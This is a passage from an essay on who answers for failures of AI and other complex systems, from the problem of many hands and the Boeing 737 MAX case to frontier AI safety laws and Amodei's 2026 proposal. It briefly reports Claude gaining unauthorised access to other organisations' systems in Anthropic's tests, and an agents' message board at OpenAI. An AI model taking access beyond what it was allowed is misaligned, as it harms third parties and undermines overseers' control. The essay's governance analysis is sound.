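Both kinds of blame concern past failures. Thompson also wants organisations to appoint people to watch for defects in the structure and to correct them or recommend changes. If the structure fails again, everyone will know who should have dealt with it. OpenAI could have used such a person in May 2026, when news of the agents' message board did not reach the people who later needed it. It is hard to blame a team for not passing on a finding if no rule required it, but someone in charge of the company's reporting lines would have had to explain why there was no such rule.

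These overseers need to be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because people usually learn how an organisation works by spending years inside it and making friends there. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the same American agency was responsible for promoting offshore drilling and for keeping it safe. Some of its senior officials had cosy relationships with the companies it regulated. The government later split the agency into three, but people who understand drilling still tend to come from the industry. Thompson suggests adding a citizens' council that would give more weight to people an accident might harm.

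He admits that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands. The extra people help only if each has a precise duty and no others that compete with it. After the loss of Nimrod XV230, the duty holder was a useful remedy because everyone knew which decisions belonged to that person.

### Do learning systems leave a gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a new problem, because there may be nobody to hold responsible for some of the harm they do. People can fairly answer for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, and a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict. In his view, society has to give up such machines or accept the gap.

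Even the developers of today's AI models cannot fully explain them. But someone who signs off on a system may know roughly how often it goes wrong without being able to predict its individual actions. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. In 10,000 independent cases it should make about 600 mistakes, and the number would usually fall between about 550 and 650. Somebody decided that 600 mistakes were acceptable and can be asked why, even though nobody can predict which patients the program will get wrong. If it makes 900 mistakes, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The new patients may differ from those in the training data, and someone should have been watching for that.

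Nissenbaum noticed in 1996 that programmers used the word "bug" to make errors sound like natural hazards. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because some errors really are unavoidable. But a person can still measure an unavoidable error rate, disclose it and decline to accept it.

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap more completely in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). He argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, such as blaming someone or demanding an explanation, that can adapt to new technology. He is willing to direct some of these practices at the machines themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with liability, accountability and blameworthiness, and that philosophers disagree about whether only humans can bear it.

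That last step is risky. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but intended nothing. Today's models may be more than bullets, but the comparison still shows how blaming a machine distracts attention from people. The sentence "Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems" accurately describes what happened in Anthropic's tests, but it omits the configuration error that had put the model online.

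Matthias is right about a narrower set of cases. A company may test a model as well as anyone could, release it on reasonable terms and still cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, as when a carefully tested drug turns out to have a rare side effect. The company can still owe the victims compensation and the public an explanation. Its excuse would be much weaker if its staff had known that their tests could not settle the question and released the model without telling the signatory.

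### When blame settles on a convenient person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system often protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame for an accident. The operator may have had little control, but was the last person to act. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who suddenly had to take over in a confusing situation, lost control.

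Something similar can happen to people inside the company that made the technology. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Mark Forkner, the aircraft's chief technical pilot during its development, dealt with the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots would need. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to operate at low speeds. In November 2016, after a simulator session, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The FAA group did not learn of the change, and its final report on training did not mention MCAS.

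Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in 2021, arguing that he had discovered the change and hidden it so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about it and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation.

Forkner was a convenient defendant because he had written an incriminating message and his job put him between the company and its regulator. But he had not designed MCAS, let it depend on a single sensor, or made it a commercial goal to avoid simulator training. Boeing had already settled its own case in January 2021 for more than $2.5 billion, less than a tenth of which was a criminal fine. The settlement attributed the deception of the FAA to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

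The acquittal does not prove that Forkner did nothing wrong, because the jurors only had to doubt that he was guilty of fraud. Still, a conviction would have explained very little about why the aircraft crashed. When one person is blamed for a failure, we should ask whether that person had the authority and the information to prevent it. Forkner had neither for the design of the software, whereas the PRA's findings indicate that Abarca had both for the supervision of TSB's supplier.

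### What the law asks of AI developers

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to specifying who inside a company must answer for a model. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, has compared the code's requirements with the published rules of eight companies. Signatories must base decisions to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model on whether they judge its "systemic" risks acceptable. They must assign and document responsibility for owning risks, monitoring them, overseeing the process and checking that it works, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information. They must also keep records of important risk decisions, with reasons, for at least ten years.

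This would help with several failures in earlier cases. An investigator could find out who owned a risk and why the company had accepted it, and an overseer without adequate staff could point to a broken commitment.

American states have concentrated on making companies publish their rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, since a company that commits to less has a lower risk of being fined.

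New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can discover that a company ignored its own rules, but companies now release models so often that an annual audit will usually come after the decisions it examines.

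None of these four sets of rules appears to require a named person to certify that a model is safe, though the EU code does require companies to assign people responsibility for risks. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance, but the governor vetoed it.

Requiring a signature would not be enough by itself, as Knight's certificate showed. But the SEC at least knew who had signed the certificate and what that person had relied on. Anyone investigating the release of GPT-6 Astra would first have to ask OpenAI who approved it.

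### Clear decisions, unclear owners

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published their study of twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

| What the framework should set out | Result among the twelve companies |
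|---|---|
| How the company makes go/no-go decisions | Ten scored 50% or more; six of these scored 75% |
| Who owns each risk | Microsoft scored 75%; nine scored 25% or less |
| A senior risk officer | Anthropic scored 75%; eight scored zero |
| A management committee for risk | G42 scored 90%; nine scored zero |
| Internal audit | Microsoft scored 50%; seven scored zero |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to report without interference | All twelve scored zero |

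Most companies had therefore described how they would decide whether to release a model, but few had said who would answer for a particular danger. The good scores on go/no-go rules should be read with some caution, because the study also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over major steps such as pausing development. The Future of Life Institute found similar gaps. Meta's framework gave the decision to a leadership team without making clear who was on it, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public framework.

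Anthropic scored highly for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. The job includes both approving models and enforcing the policy. Thompson would probably want to divide these duties, as the American government did after the oil spill.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not how well they keep their commitments. They also predate the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026. Still, the youth of the science is a weak excuse for the low scores, because a company can write down who owns a risk without a breakthrough in interpretability. A company that adopted the best governance rule that any of the twelve already had on each point would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

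### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would move part of the decision outside the company. Under the proposal, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, internal use or training. Outside evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would work inside each company and check its safety practices.

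A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Finally, the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) thinks the testing and pacing rules together would come close to a licence to train.

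The new plan goes well beyond Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier proposal under which developers would have an independent evaluator publish a review. It would make the government something like a second signatory, with the power to refuse. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure so that it cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day, but Parekh notes that they proposed no government role and no enforcement.

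*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot. He wrote that testing and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

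A fixed compliance cost does weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it, and one with $50 billion only 0.04%. How much this matters depends on whom the law covers. New York exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's principles concern frontier models, which few startups train. VandeHei and Allen report a common reply to Sacks, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. This reply doesn't answer the objection about costs well, because extending the rules to small models would make Sacks right. Amodei has a stronger case if the law stays narrow. A speed limit at the frontier would also bind the leading companies first, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up.

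Amodei's stake is still a good reason for others to write the details. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei agrees about self-regulation, at least in principle, and writes that nobody should trust it as a complete solution.

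Capture in the older sense, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, may be a greater danger than the kind Sacks describes. Parekh compares the embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside American banks. The evaluators would learn far more than an outsider with ten days and a redacted report, but they would also eat lunch with the staff and might hope for a job there. This is Thompson's conflict between knowledge and independence. Paying the evaluators from public funds and limiting their later employment in the industry would reduce the danger. Supervisors must also be willing to use their power. The PRA raised concerns with TSB shortly before the migration, but it still went ahead.

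Outside approval could also weaken responsibility inside the company. If a government agency has tested a model and chosen not to block it, executives may rely on that decision and check the model less carefully themselves, and they can blame the agency afterwards. Amodei responds to the problem of blame in a passage that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval. He writes that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new law. Courts would divide responsibility according to fault. The company would remain answerable, but it would still decide whether to hold any particular person responsible.
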